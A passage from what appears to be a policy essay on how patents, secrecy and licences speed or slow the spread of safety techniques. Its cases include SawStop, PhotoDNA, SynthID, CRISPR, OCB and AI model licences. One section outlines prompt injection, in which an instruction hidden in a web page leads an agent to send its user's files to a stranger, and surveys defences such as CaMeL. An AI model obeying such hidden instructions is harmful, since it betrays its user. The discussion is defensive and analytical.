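Companies therefore waited about four months for a substitute they could use through a website, and about six months for one they could retrain themselves. That is close to the six months in the example with five rivals, but partly by coincidence. The teams had a detailed paper to work from, and rebuilding a published method is usually much quicker than reinventing a secret one. Most of the training data came from a public database of protein structures, and training a system of this kind costs far less than training a leading language model.

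The accuracy figures make the systems look better than they are. Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and its replications all did much worse when a molecule bound to a protein in a way unlike their training examples. The replications seem to share AlphaFold 3's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Isomorphic has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it announced a new drug-design system that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test. It published few details of how the system works, so competitors will have to work out more of it themselves. Fast replication can therefore push an owner towards secrecy, which slows the spread of the next technique.

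### How far open models lag behind

For language models, the best available measure of diffusion speed is the gap between the leading closed models and the leading open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Most of the best Chinese models are open, and in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

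These estimates cover different periods and groups of models, so they don't show a steady trend. But they suggest that a secret technique seldom gives a developer a lead of several years in general capability. The lag for a particular technique could be shorter or longer, because a competitor can match a model's benchmark scores with more data, more computing power or a different method. The university's method might not show up in these scores, since most benchmarks measure whether a model can complete a task, not whether it stays within its permissions.

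Reasoning models are a clearer example of one technique spreading. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities. DeepSeek published the weights and described its training method, so other developers no longer had to reinvent the technique.

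### How techniques leak

Competitors can sometimes copy a technique's effects by distillation instead of reinventing the technique. A developer sends many prompts to another company's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 training examples for less than $500. They used these to teach a small version of Meta's Llama to follow instructions, and named the result Alpaca.

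Developers now treat distillation as a serious commercial threat. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's account doesn't show how much the alleged exchanges improved the other companies' models. A company can ban distillation in its terms of use, limit suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, but selling access to a model still reveals some of what it does.

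Distillation could also get around the university's patent. Suppose the exclusive licensee sells agents that reliably refuse to exceed their permissions. A competitor could record how these agents behave on thousands of tasks and train its own agents to imitate them. If the patent claims only the steps of the original training method, the competitor may not infringe it. But its agents might still fail to refuse in rare situations, which the recordings are less likely to include.

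Techniques also spread when staff change employers, whether individually or through a licence-and-hire deal. All eight people who wrote the 2017 transformer paper eventually left Google, though Noam Shazeer later returned. An engineer who has seen several approaches fail may steer a new team away from them without disclosing a trade secret.

If one of the five rivals in the example hires such an engineer and its rate of reinvention rises from 0.4 to 2 per year, the average wait for the first reinvention falls from six months to just over three.

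## Protective techniques held by one owner

Drug companies that wait six months for a protein model lose some time and business, but if manufacturers wait years for a technique that prevents injuries, people get hurt in the meantime. The technique's owner may still prefer that they wait, because the only supplier of a safe product can charge more for it, even though the public is better off when every supplier's product is safe.

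In a hypothetical case, an owner makes $150 on each product it sells and could license its technique to a competitor for a royalty of $24 per unit. Licensing is profitable only if fewer than 16 per cent of the competitor's units (24 divided by 150) replace a sale the owner would have made. An owner with no product has no sales to lose and would gain from almost any royalty, but an owner with an established product may refuse even a generous one because it could lose more in sales than it earns in royalties.

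The owner of the SawStop table saw technology refused to share it for this reason, but the case also supports the usual defence of exclusivity, that the profits pay for the invention.

### A saw that stops when it touches a finger

On a table saw, the user pushes wood by hand into a spinning blade that sticks up through the table. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented a way to stop the blade when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and contact with a finger changes the signal. According to Woodworking Network, a spring then drives a block of aluminium into the blade, which stops and drops below the table. The user usually gets a small cut and has to replace the block and the blade.

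Gass first tried to license the system to toolmakers. According to Hackaday (2017), Ryobi nearly agreed in 2002 to pay a royalty of 3 per cent of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 8 per cent if the industry adopted the system, but it never signed. Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost* reports that toolmakers later called the technology "commercially unproven" and the royalties unreasonable. Gass and his partners left their jobs, found a manufacturer in Taiwan and began selling their own saws in 2004. In April 2003, they had asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set a performance standard for systems that protect users from the blade.

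By 2011, SawStop no longer wanted to license its technology. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes letters that Grizzly, a competitor, later gave to the CPSC. Gass told Grizzly that its royalties would bring in less than SawStop could earn by selling the same number of saws itself. This is the same calculation as above, except that the owner now has sales to lose. He promised non-discriminatory licences to all manufacturers if the CPSC made such systems compulsory. When Grizzly asked again in 2023, SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." Grizzly chose which letters to submit, but the 2023 reply is hard to read as anything except a refusal.

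SawStop blamed the manufacturers, and in 2014 it sued a group of them for allegedly agreeing not to license its technology. A federal appeals court revived the boycott claim in 2015, as Benedict explains, but in 2018 the same court, in an opinion by Judge Agee, affirmed a ruling that SawStop had sued too late. The courts therefore never settled whether there had been a boycott. Stanley Black & Decker, one of the defendants, however, told the CPSC that SawStop had been turning Grizzly down since 2002 and had refused Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009.

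### How SawStop removed a rival saw

Bosch developed its own safe saw, the REAXX, which used a gas cartridge to push the blade below the table without stopping its spin. The blade survived, and each $100 cartridge could be used twice. A SawStop user needed a $95 cartridge and usually a new blade after each activation. The two saws performed about equally well in tests described in CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Over 11 runs each, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into an artificial finger, and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

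SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. A judge at the agency found Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents but not two others (U.S. International Trade Commission (2017)). In January 2017 the agency banned imports of the infringing saws and ordered Bosch's American subsidiary to stop selling them. Bosch had designed a different way to move the blade, but its saws still infringed the patents. Gass said Bosch had left SawStop "no alternative" and that SawStop was defending its investment (SawStop).

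This route suits owners who want to exclude a competitor, because the trade commission doesn't apply the *eBay* test that makes injunctions harder to get in court. The commission must consider public health and welfare, but it still banned a saw that prevented amputations. The route would be less useful against a foreign AI developer, because the Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has no power over data sent electronically, which would seem to include model weights.

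Bosch lost its appeal in 2018 and had agreed a licence with SawStop by December of that year. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition for a Modification Proceeding* (2019) explains that the ban already allowed licensed sales. Even with a licence, Bosch was selling no such saw in the United States in late 2023.

### The rule that would have made safe saws compulsory

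The CPSC published the most developed version of its rule in 2023, 20 years after Gass's petition. The proposal limited a saw to cutting 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. The agency estimated that table saw blades caused 49,176 medically treated injuries in 2017, about 9 per cent of them amputations. Emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no statistically significant change, although SawStop was selling its saws throughout that period. SawStop's cheapest model cost $900, while basic saws from other companies started below $150.

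The CPSC expected the rule to produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, mostly by preventing amputations. It also expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent.

The CPSC left royalties out of these figures because it counted them as a transfer between companies, not a cost to society, though buyers would still have paid them. At Ryobi's proposed 8 per cent, the royalty on a saw that wholesaled for $300 would be $24, far less than the $285 to $700 that the CPSC expected the rule to add to the price of a small saw. The bigger risk was that SawStop would refuse to license, or demand much more once the law left manufacturers no alternative.

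Manufacturers, woodworkers and a federal advocate for small businesses objected that the rule would create a monopoly. The CPSC replied that it was requiring a result, not a particular technology, and that manufacturers would have three years to find their own methods. It pointed to the Austrian company Felder, whose newer system senses a hand before it touches the blade. This reply was fairly weak, because Felder offered its system on a saw that cost more than $25,000, and Bosch had already shown that a different mechanism could still infringe. The agency also conceded that small manufacturers might leave the market if they could not get licences, and that it had no authority to license patents itself.

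In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a commissioner who supported the rule called the patent objection a "red herring", since the estimated benefits already assumed that companies would struggle to get licences or would have to invent something new. The statement also claims that the three-year wait would mean 150,000 more severe injuries. That is about the total number of medically treated blade injuries over three years, and only a tenth of those lead to a hospital stay. Old saws would also stay in use for years after the rule took effect, so an earlier date would probably have prevented thousands of injuries, but far fewer than the commissioner suggested.

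In February 2024 SawStop (2024) offered to give up one patent on the day the rule took effect. It said opponents had identified that patent as their main obstacle. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, defended the company's right to profit from its invention, while some commissioners accused it of "rent-seeking" (Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*). *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) noted that SawStop had more than 100 patents and that Howard, who told the two commissioners "We are not a gatekeeper," had avoided committing to license the rest. Three months after the offer, SawStop sued Felder, the CPSC's main example of an independent competitor, over three other patents. The companies settled that July, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*.

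The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally withdrew it on 29 September (Federal Register (2025)). Peter Feldman, by then the acting chairman, said the agency would not waste resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors" (CPSC). He was talking about several rules, but he had called SawStop a gatekeeper the year before, and the company has had a German parent since 2017. The agency's new leadership disliked regulation and might have withdrawn the rule anyway.

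SawStop's exclusivity therefore slowed the spread of safe saws by keeping a competitor's saw off the market and giving opponents of the rule one of their best arguments. But the large toolmakers had a chance to adopt the system in 2002 and turned it down. Without patents, Gass might then have had no business to build. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* notes that some of SawStop's patents have expired and that Felder and Altendorf offer rival systems.

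### Two owners that charged nothing

Volvo had a similar choice in 1959, when its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt. Unlike a lap belt, which leaves the chest free to swing forward in a crash, Bohlin's belt holds the chest and hips with one continuous strap, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand. Volvo patented the design and let other carmakers use it for free.

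Free licensing cost Volvo less than it would have cost SawStop. Volvo sold whole cars and could build a reputation for safety even if its competitors fitted the same belt, while SawStop had little to set its saws apart except the safety system. Free licensing also wasn't enough to get people to wear the belts. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about 14 per cent of Americans were using them in the early 1980s, before states began requiring people to wear them.

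Microsoft kept more control over PhotoDNA, which helps online services find known images of child sexual abuse. It developed the program in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. PhotoDNA converts an image into a list of numbers that stays nearly the same if the image is resized or its colours change slightly. A service compares these numbers with those of images that investigators have already identified, so nobody has to distribute the images.

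Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA free of charge, but only to organisations it approves. An offender with a copy of the program could keep altering an image until it no longer matched. Microsoft therefore had a safety reason to control access, and it admitted many services while keeping offenders out. PhotoDNA is probably the best model for AI safeguards that stop working when attackers can study them, but this approach depends on the owner being willing to approve its competitors, as Microsoft was.

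### Who can use Google's watermark

Google faces the same problem with SynthID, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise it later. For text, SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding words to score the possible next words. The model tends to choose words with higher scores, but readers don't notice the difference. A detector with the key checks whether the text scores higher than it would by chance. Rewriting the text weakens the signal, and the signal is hard to detect in short answers.

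A watermark is more useful when more developers use one. If only Google marks its images, the absence of a mark says nothing about whether an image is real. Google had opened some parts of SynthID much further than others by the start of 2026:

| Part of SynthID | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Watermarks for images, audio and video | Google's own products, and selected partners such as Nvidia |
| Code for watermarking text | Anyone, for free, since October 2024 |
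| Detection website | Journalists, researchers and others whom Google admitted from a waiting list, since May 2025 |
| Image and video checks in the Gemini app | Gemini users, since late 2025 |

Google released its text-watermarking code under the Apache licence, a common open-source licence that also licenses any of the contributor's patents that the code would infringe. Another developer can therefore watermark its own chatbot's text without fearing a patent suit from Google over that code. The developer still can't use the code to detect text from Gemini, because it doesn't include Google's secret keys.

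Restricting access to the detector makes it harder for a forger to keep editing a picture until it passes undetected, but it also leaves newspapers without access unable to check whether a picture came from Google's models. Google accepted some risk of forgers evading the detector in exchange for wider use when it put checks in a consumer app. Limiting how often each person can run a check would slow forgers down.

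### Patents on defences against prompt injection

Watermarks help people recognise AI output. Other safeguards protect the AI system itself, for example against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page for an agent to send its user's files to a stranger, and the agent might follow it.

Preamble, a small American AI security company, says it reported this weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. It obtained a US patent on a defence in October 2024. The patent describes a system that labels instructions as trusted or untrusted and represents them with separate sets of tokens, so that a model can't confuse them. The system also uses reinforcement learning to help remove the untrusted instructions.

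Developers that want to avoid the patent have other options. In 2024 OpenAI published a way to train models to prioritize OpenAI's rules over the developer's instructions, the developer's over the user's, and all of these over text from outside sources. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and its collaborators published in 2025, leaves the model unchanged. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions. An email could supply a wrong address, for example, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

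CaMeL appears to fall well outside a claim that requires separate sets of tokens, although that depends on the exact wording of Preamble's claims. It is unclear whether Preamble has tried to enforce the patent. Enforcement would mainly threaten developers that had separated trusted and untrusted text inside the model, an idea obvious enough that several groups have tried it. They might have to pay, redesign a working defence or argue that the patent is invalid.

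### What the leading laboratories share

The large AI developers seem to publish many of their safety methods but withhold the finished tools. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", for example, are separate models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed, has a model generate examples that follow or break them, and trains the classifiers on the examples. In an early 2025 paper, it reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but required about 24 per cent more computing. In January 2026 it published a version that required only about 1 per cent more.

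Competitors can copy the method, but Anthropic hasn't released the classifiers it uses or all the data used to build them. A competitor has to generate its own examples and tune its classifiers to block attacks without refusing too many harmless questions. A competent AI developer could probably do this in months.

OpenAI went further in October 2025 and released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that classify content according to a policy the user writes. The Apache licence lets anyone run or modify them. In January 2026 Anthropic gave up its copyright in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. A competitor can therefore train on the same text, but this doesn't reveal how Anthropic gets a model to follow it.

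Laboratories sometimes give each other access to their models without sharing their training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models for problems such as deception and misuse, and relaxed some of their outer safeguards to make the tests possible. Each learned about weaknesses in its own models.

These examples may overstate how open the laboratories are, because outsiders mostly see what a laboratory chooses to publish. A company that found a much better way to keep agents within their permissions might not disclose it, because customers would pay more for reliable agents. PatentVest found that leading developers seldom patent their underlying science, but they could be keeping it secret instead, which would leave even less public evidence. The incentive to share is probably strongest for safeguards against misuse, because one company's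 accident can lead to regulation of all of them, and weakest for methods that also improve the product.

### When the law requires a patented method

A law that requires safety can strengthen a patent owner's bargaining position. Before the law, a manufacturer can refuse a high royalty and sell the less safe product, but afterwards it has to pay, find another method or leave the market. Using this pressure to charge more than the invention was worth before the law is called patent hold-up.

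Industries that write technical standards have a partial remedy. Their standards bodies often ask the owners of essential patents, which nobody can avoid while following the standard, to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The owner still earns royalties, but it must license any company willing to pay a reasonable rate and can't charge one much more than another in a similar position. Stanley Black & Decker asked the CPSC to demand this promise from SawStop. In the comments that Stuart quotes, it also wanted SawStop to give up injunctions against manufacturers willing to pay.

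Stanley Black & Decker argued that the royalty should be based on the value of the sensing and braking mechanism rather than the price of the whole saw. The parts cost only $58 to $74, so at 8 per cent the royalty would fall from $24 to $5 or $6. SawStop could reasonably answer that the parts are cheap but people pay for the idea. It could also ask for a higher percentage of the smaller amount.

Courts sometimes have to decide what royalty is reasonable when a patent owner has promised to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle set the royalties Microsoft owed Motorola for patents on video and Wi-Fi standards at about $1.8 million a year. Motorola's opening offer would reportedly have cost Microsoft about $4 billion a year. The parties can therefore disagree widely about the price even with a FRAND promise, and a small manufacturer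 may not be able to afford the lawsuit that settles it.

A legislature can also give the government power over the patent. The US Clean Air Act lets a court order a licence on reasonable terms if companies need a patented method to meet certain pollution limits and have no reasonable alternative. The CPSC had no similar provision to rely on. SawStop's 2011 promise was non-discriminatory but did not commit the company to a fair price, and it would have been hard to enforce.

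Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring a result, as the CPSC tried to do. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, without requiring SynthID or any other watermarking product. This approach works only if there are good alternatives and the regulator can measure the result. The CPSC could push a rubber probe into a blade and measure the cut. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI agent will stay within its permissions, and a developer could train its agents to behave well on whatever tasks the regulator chose.

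A regulator without a good test may require a known method instead. If it required the university's method, the exclusive licensee would control whether its competitors could legally sell agents. To prevent this, the university could include a clause in the licence saying that exclusivity ends if a law or official standard requires the method, and that everyone can then have a licence on FRAND terms. The developer would probably pay less for a licence with that clause. The clause would also have to cover the university's training data and practical help, since a patent licence alone might not be enough to comply.

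## Using a licence to prevent harmful use

The owner's power to refuse licences seems to be an advantage when a technique is hazardous. Suppose the university's laboratory finds that reversing the reward in its training method produces agents that are very good at getting around access controls. Both criminals and companies that test their customers' security would want such agents. The university could patent the reversed method and license it only to the security companies, on terms that forbid attacks on anyone who hasn't agreed to be tested.

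The plan depends on five premises:

1. The university holds a right that a court will enforce.
2. It can see who is using the method.
3. The people it refuses have no good substitute.
4. It stays willing and able to enforce the right for as long as the method is dangerous.
5. It doesn't spread the method by patenting it.

A licence will restrain harmful use if the owner has a legal right to exclude users, can get evidence of infringement, keeps enforcing the right and keeps the technique secret, and if users have no substitute for it. An owner needs much the same right, evidence and lack of substitutes to exclude a commercial rival, and AI patents are often weak on all three. Continued enforcement and secrecy matter more here than they do in business. A company that wants to make money from a patent can ignore an occasional infringer, and it loses little when the patent office publishes its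 application. An owner trying to prevent attacks may fail because of one infringer or one careful reader of the application.

### Whether the owner keeps enforcing

A patent on the reversed method could last 20 years, and throughout that time the university would have to pay renewal fees, look for infringers and sue them. A US patent suit that goes to trial commonly costs millions of dollars. An owner that refuses most licences earns little from the patent to cover these costs, and may eventually sell it to someone with different views. If the owner has a 95 per cent chance each year of staying both willing and able to enforce the patent, the chance that it remains so for all 20 years is about 36 per cent.

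Restricting use also costs the licensor more as a technique becomes more valuable. Licensees usually expect a discount for accepting restrictions, as *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) points out. A university that would turn down $1 million to lift a restriction might find $100 million much harder to refuse.

### Whether the patent spreads the hazard

A patent application also explains how to carry out the technique, and most patent offices publish it after 18 months. A US applicant can keep the application secret until the patent is granted, but only by promising not to file abroad. The university would therefore have to choose between delaying publication and having rights in more countries.

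Whether publication does more harm than the patent prevents depends on how soon others would have found the method anyway. Suppose ten groups would use it for attacks if they knew about it. If the university keeps the method secret, they have to wait until someone else reinvents and publishes it. If the university patents it, all ten can read the application after 18 months, and the patent stops only some of them. The table shows the total years of harmful use across the groups over the next decade.

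| When others would have reinvented the method | University keeps quiet | Patent that stops three groups | Patent that stops eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 80 | 59.5 | 17 |
| After 5 years | 50 | 59.5 | 17 |
| After 8 years | 20 | 59.5 | 17 |

A patent that stops eight of the ten groups reduces harm in every row. One that stops only three reduces harm if reinvention was close, but roughly triples it if reinvention was eight years away. Three is probably more realistic for attackers, since many are anonymous or live in countries where the university has no patent. The numbers are invented, but they show that patenting is riskiest for methods that are furthest ahead of everyone else's.

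### Szilard's secret patent

The physicist Leo Szilard found a way to patent a dangerous invention without publishing it. In 1933 he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He began filing British patent applications in March 1934. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

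At the time, an inventor could keep a British patent secret only by assigning it to the government. Szilard divided his application in two and let the patent office publish the part on making radioactive elements. He offered the part on chain reactions to the government for free. The War Office refused it in October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936. That part stayed secret until September 1949.

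The secret patent met the premise about publication but probably did nothing to delay the bomb. It had no force in Germany, the country Szilard came to fear most, and nobody could avoid infringing a patent they didn't know existed. In practice it was only a secret document, and it wasn't very dangerous because Szilard had not identified an element that would work. His main candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

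Within weeks of asking the British Admiralty to stop keeping his chain-reaction patent secret, Leo Szilard learned that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin, and he cancelled the request by telegram. German chemists had published the missing step towards a bomb without needing his patent. He now had to persuade other physicists not to disclose experiments that any well-equipped laboratory could do.

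On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and the United States discuss chain reactions only in private. A month later, Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed at Columbia University that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, and Enrico Fermi's team there found the same. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to hold them. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority.

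Then Joliot's team published its own results in *Nature*. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists had agreed to stop publishing, and Joliot refused. Szilard still wanted to withhold the Columbia group's results. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to join them, because the group could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. Fermi thought there was no longer any point, and the head of the department, who had been told wrongly that the results were already common knowledge in Illinois, decided to publish. Szilard's one contact there had promised to keep them secret.

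Szilard's argument about Joliot was fairly good, and a less confused decision might have kept the Columbia papers secret for longer. But he needed every laboratory that could repeat the experiment to cooperate, and a patent on his own idea could not make them do so. An AI laboratory that patented or hid a hazardous method would face the same problem if several competitors were close to finding it.

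### Restrictions in CRISPR licences

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, had a stronger position with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. It owned what many considered the foundational patents, although the University of California was challenging them. Scientists had also already published the technique it was licensing, so its patents disclosed little that was new.

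Guerrini and colleagues describe two of the Broad's licences. In 2014, the start-up Editas Medicine took an exclusive licence for preventing and treating human disease. In 2016, the agricultural company Monsanto took a licence for uses such as drought-resistant seeds.

| Licensee | What the licence forbids | The concern |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto | Gene drives, which make an altered gene spread quickly through a population | Damage to ecosystems, or the extinction of a species |
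| Monsanto | Sterile "terminator" seeds | Farmers would have to buy new seeds every year |
| Monsanto | Research aimed at selling tobacco products | Smoking might do more harm to public health |
| Editas | Changing human embryos, eggs or sperm for any purpose | Future generations would inherit the changes |
| Editas | Changing animal cells to create or sell organs for human transplants | Ethical objections and safety |

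Guerrini and colleagues make a good case for licence terms that prohibit harmful uses. A patent owner can act alone and quickly, while a law needs broad agreement. A court can enforce a licence but usually can't enforce a professional guideline. The parties can tailor the restriction to one company's work, and the licensee may respect the terms more because it helped negotiate them. The patent also expires, so the restriction gives legislators time to decide without binding them permanently.

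Guerrini and colleagues also note that restrictions lower the price of a licence, and that an institution may not want to judge what is good for people it has never consulted. Owners might also choose inconsistent restrictions, or decide that a widely condemned use is too lucrative to forbid. The researchers therefore want owners to publish their restrictions and explain them, and they see licences as adding to public regulation, not replacing it.

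It is hard to tell whether the Broad's terms prevented anything, because the licensees had little reason to do what the terms forbade. Monsanto had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, so it gave up little by accepting that ban. Editas was developing treatments for patients, and altering embryos would have been a legal and commercial disaster for it.

The clearest violation of the norm against editing embryos was by a scientist working outside the licences. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Editas's promise did not bind him, and a patent suit would have been a poor remedy after the twins were born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

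The Broad's approach is more promising for harms that require a large company. Nobody can secretly sell a genetically altered seed across the United States, and a seed company has customers, factories and investors to protect. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who worked on gene drives at MIT, planned to use patents against a harder target, academics who built gene drives without disclosing their research plans and safety measures. His plan was clever because it would make researchers disclose their work without requiring the patent owner to judge which experiments are acceptable, although the owner would still have to find those who didn't comply.

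### An encryption method that the military could not use

Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, tried to keep one group from using OCB, an encryption method he developed and otherwise gave away almost freely. OCB specifies how to apply AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks, to a whole message so that an eavesdropper can't read it and the recipient can tell if anyone has altered it. It does both in little more time than encryption alone.

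In January 2013 Rogaway published his *License for Non-Military Software Implementations of OCB*, which charged nothing and imposed few conditions on civilians:

| Who wanted to use OCB | What the licence allowed |
|---|---|
| Academic and commercial researchers | Free use, in software or hardware |
| Anyone with no commercial purpose | Free use, in software or hardware |
| Companies selling software for ordinary computers | Free use, if they included the text of the licence |
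| Companies selling special-purpose chips or embedded devices | No permission, so they needed a separate agreement |
| Military, intelligence and related users | No permission |

A user who sued anyone over a permitted use of OCB lost the licence automatically. Rogaway later explained in *OCB is Free* that this term was meant to discourage other patent owners from suing OCB users. He also said he wanted to keep his work out of military projects.

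The licence defined military use by the organisations involved. It excluded any use by the US armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or their foreign counterparts, as well as any use in cooperation with them, on their behalf or paid for by them. This spared Rogaway from having to say which activities were military, but it produced strange results. The Department of Energy designs nuclear weapons, but it also pays for a lot of civilian science. If it paid a university to study solar panels, the university couldn't use OCB to encrypt the data, even though the same licence allowed academic research in general.

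The definition was also hard to apply to people further down the supply chain. In a 2021 mailing-list post (*AES GCM insecure vs OCB1/OCB3*), the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked what happens when a stranger downloads an open-source program and uses it on a job for a defence contractor. He also asked about a program that processes card payments in a shop on a military base, and about a large vendor with thousands of customers worldwide. He thought the restriction was laudable, but he also thought the potential legal trouble made OCB unusable in practice.

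Some of this worry may have been unnecessary, because Rogaway offered a separate licence for open-source software and another for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But programmers had to work out which of the three licences applied to them. The extra licences also weakened the restriction. Gurney (2021), in the same discussion as Gutmann, suggested that a military user could avoid the restriction by using OpenSSL.

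Most developers used GCM, a competing method that also encrypts a message and detects changes to it. Its designers had kept it free of patents, and the US standards agency approved it in 2007. Support for GCM later became mandatory in TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. McDonald (2021), in *OCB patents are abandoned; freely usable*, noted that OCB is faster. OCB's patents probably contributed more to GCM's success than the military clause did, since programmers could avoid them by choosing GCM. The clause can't be the main reason, because GCM already had a lead of several years when Rogaway published the 2013 licence.

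The armed forces could also use GCM, and even without it, Rogaway couldn't have obtained an injunction against the US government. His restriction therefore put almost no pressure on the people he wanted to exclude, while civilians had to give up a faster method or ask a lawyer. He wrote in *OCB is Free* that the licensing had "proved to be ineffective".

Rogaway deliberately let the patents lapse by no longer paying the renewal fees. Callas (2021) noticed this in the patent office's records, asked him about it, and reported that Rogaway wanted to settle the matter "without license games". Few people knew about the lapse, and in February 2021 Wouters (2021) wrote that, as far as he could see, OCB was still not allowed in IPsec, a protocol for securing internet connections. Later that month, Rogaway confirmed in *OCB patents are abandoned; freely usable* (2021) that anyone could use OCB.

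Two days after that announcement, Werner Koch, the lead developer of the encryption program GnuPG, told the group that maintains the OpenPGP email standard that it might now be able to make OCB mandatory (*OCB statement from Rogaway*, 2021). The 2024 version of the standard did so. Rogaway's decision may not have been the only reason, because an IBM patent that might also have covered OCB was due to expire in November 2022, according to an exchange in *First remarks on the last I-D*. On the web, OCB came too late to replace GCM, which browsers, servers and processors already supported.

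The OCB licence failed mainly because users had a good substitute and Rogaway couldn't track the method through the supply chain. He eventually gave up enforcing his terms too, probably because of these problems, since an owner has little reason to keep paying for a restriction that isn't working.

### Licences that restrict what AI models may do

Many AI developers have tried the same approach with models whose weights anyone can download. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, let people use and modify a model but forbid certain uses, such as building weapons, deceiving the public or making medical decisions without proper safeguards. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models come with similar terms.

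Licences that restrict how a model may be used are common. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1 per cent of those, or roughly 78,000, had one that restricted use. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing but cite an earlier study in which the share had passed 20 per cent. The two studies may have counted differently, or the number of restricted models could be growing while their share falls.

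There is much less evidence on whether users comply. McDuff and colleagues report no compliance rate, and they call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". A scanner can find a restricted model's code inside another program, but it usually can't detect what people use the program for. Watermarks and hidden fingerprints might help identify which model produced a text, but someone would still have to notice the text and connect it to a forbidden use. Small developers rarely have the staff for this.

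In one discouraging case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back. Within days, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. It may have had good reasons, but the restriction depended on Meta's policy, which changed quickly.

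Users who dislike a restriction can often choose another model. In McDuff and colleagues' data, 61.5 per cent of licensed models came with ordinary open-source licences, which do not prohibit particular uses. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released its more capable successor, R1, under the permissive MIT licence. The legal basis for the restrictions is also uncertain. No court had tested them when McDuff and colleagues wrote. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright does not protect model weights. If they are right, a developer may have no claim against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

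RAIL terms may still influence large companies, whose lawyers read licences and whose employees can report violations. The terms also give a developer a reason to refuse support to a customer. Neither effect is much help against a criminal or a foreign military.

### Making the restrictions spread

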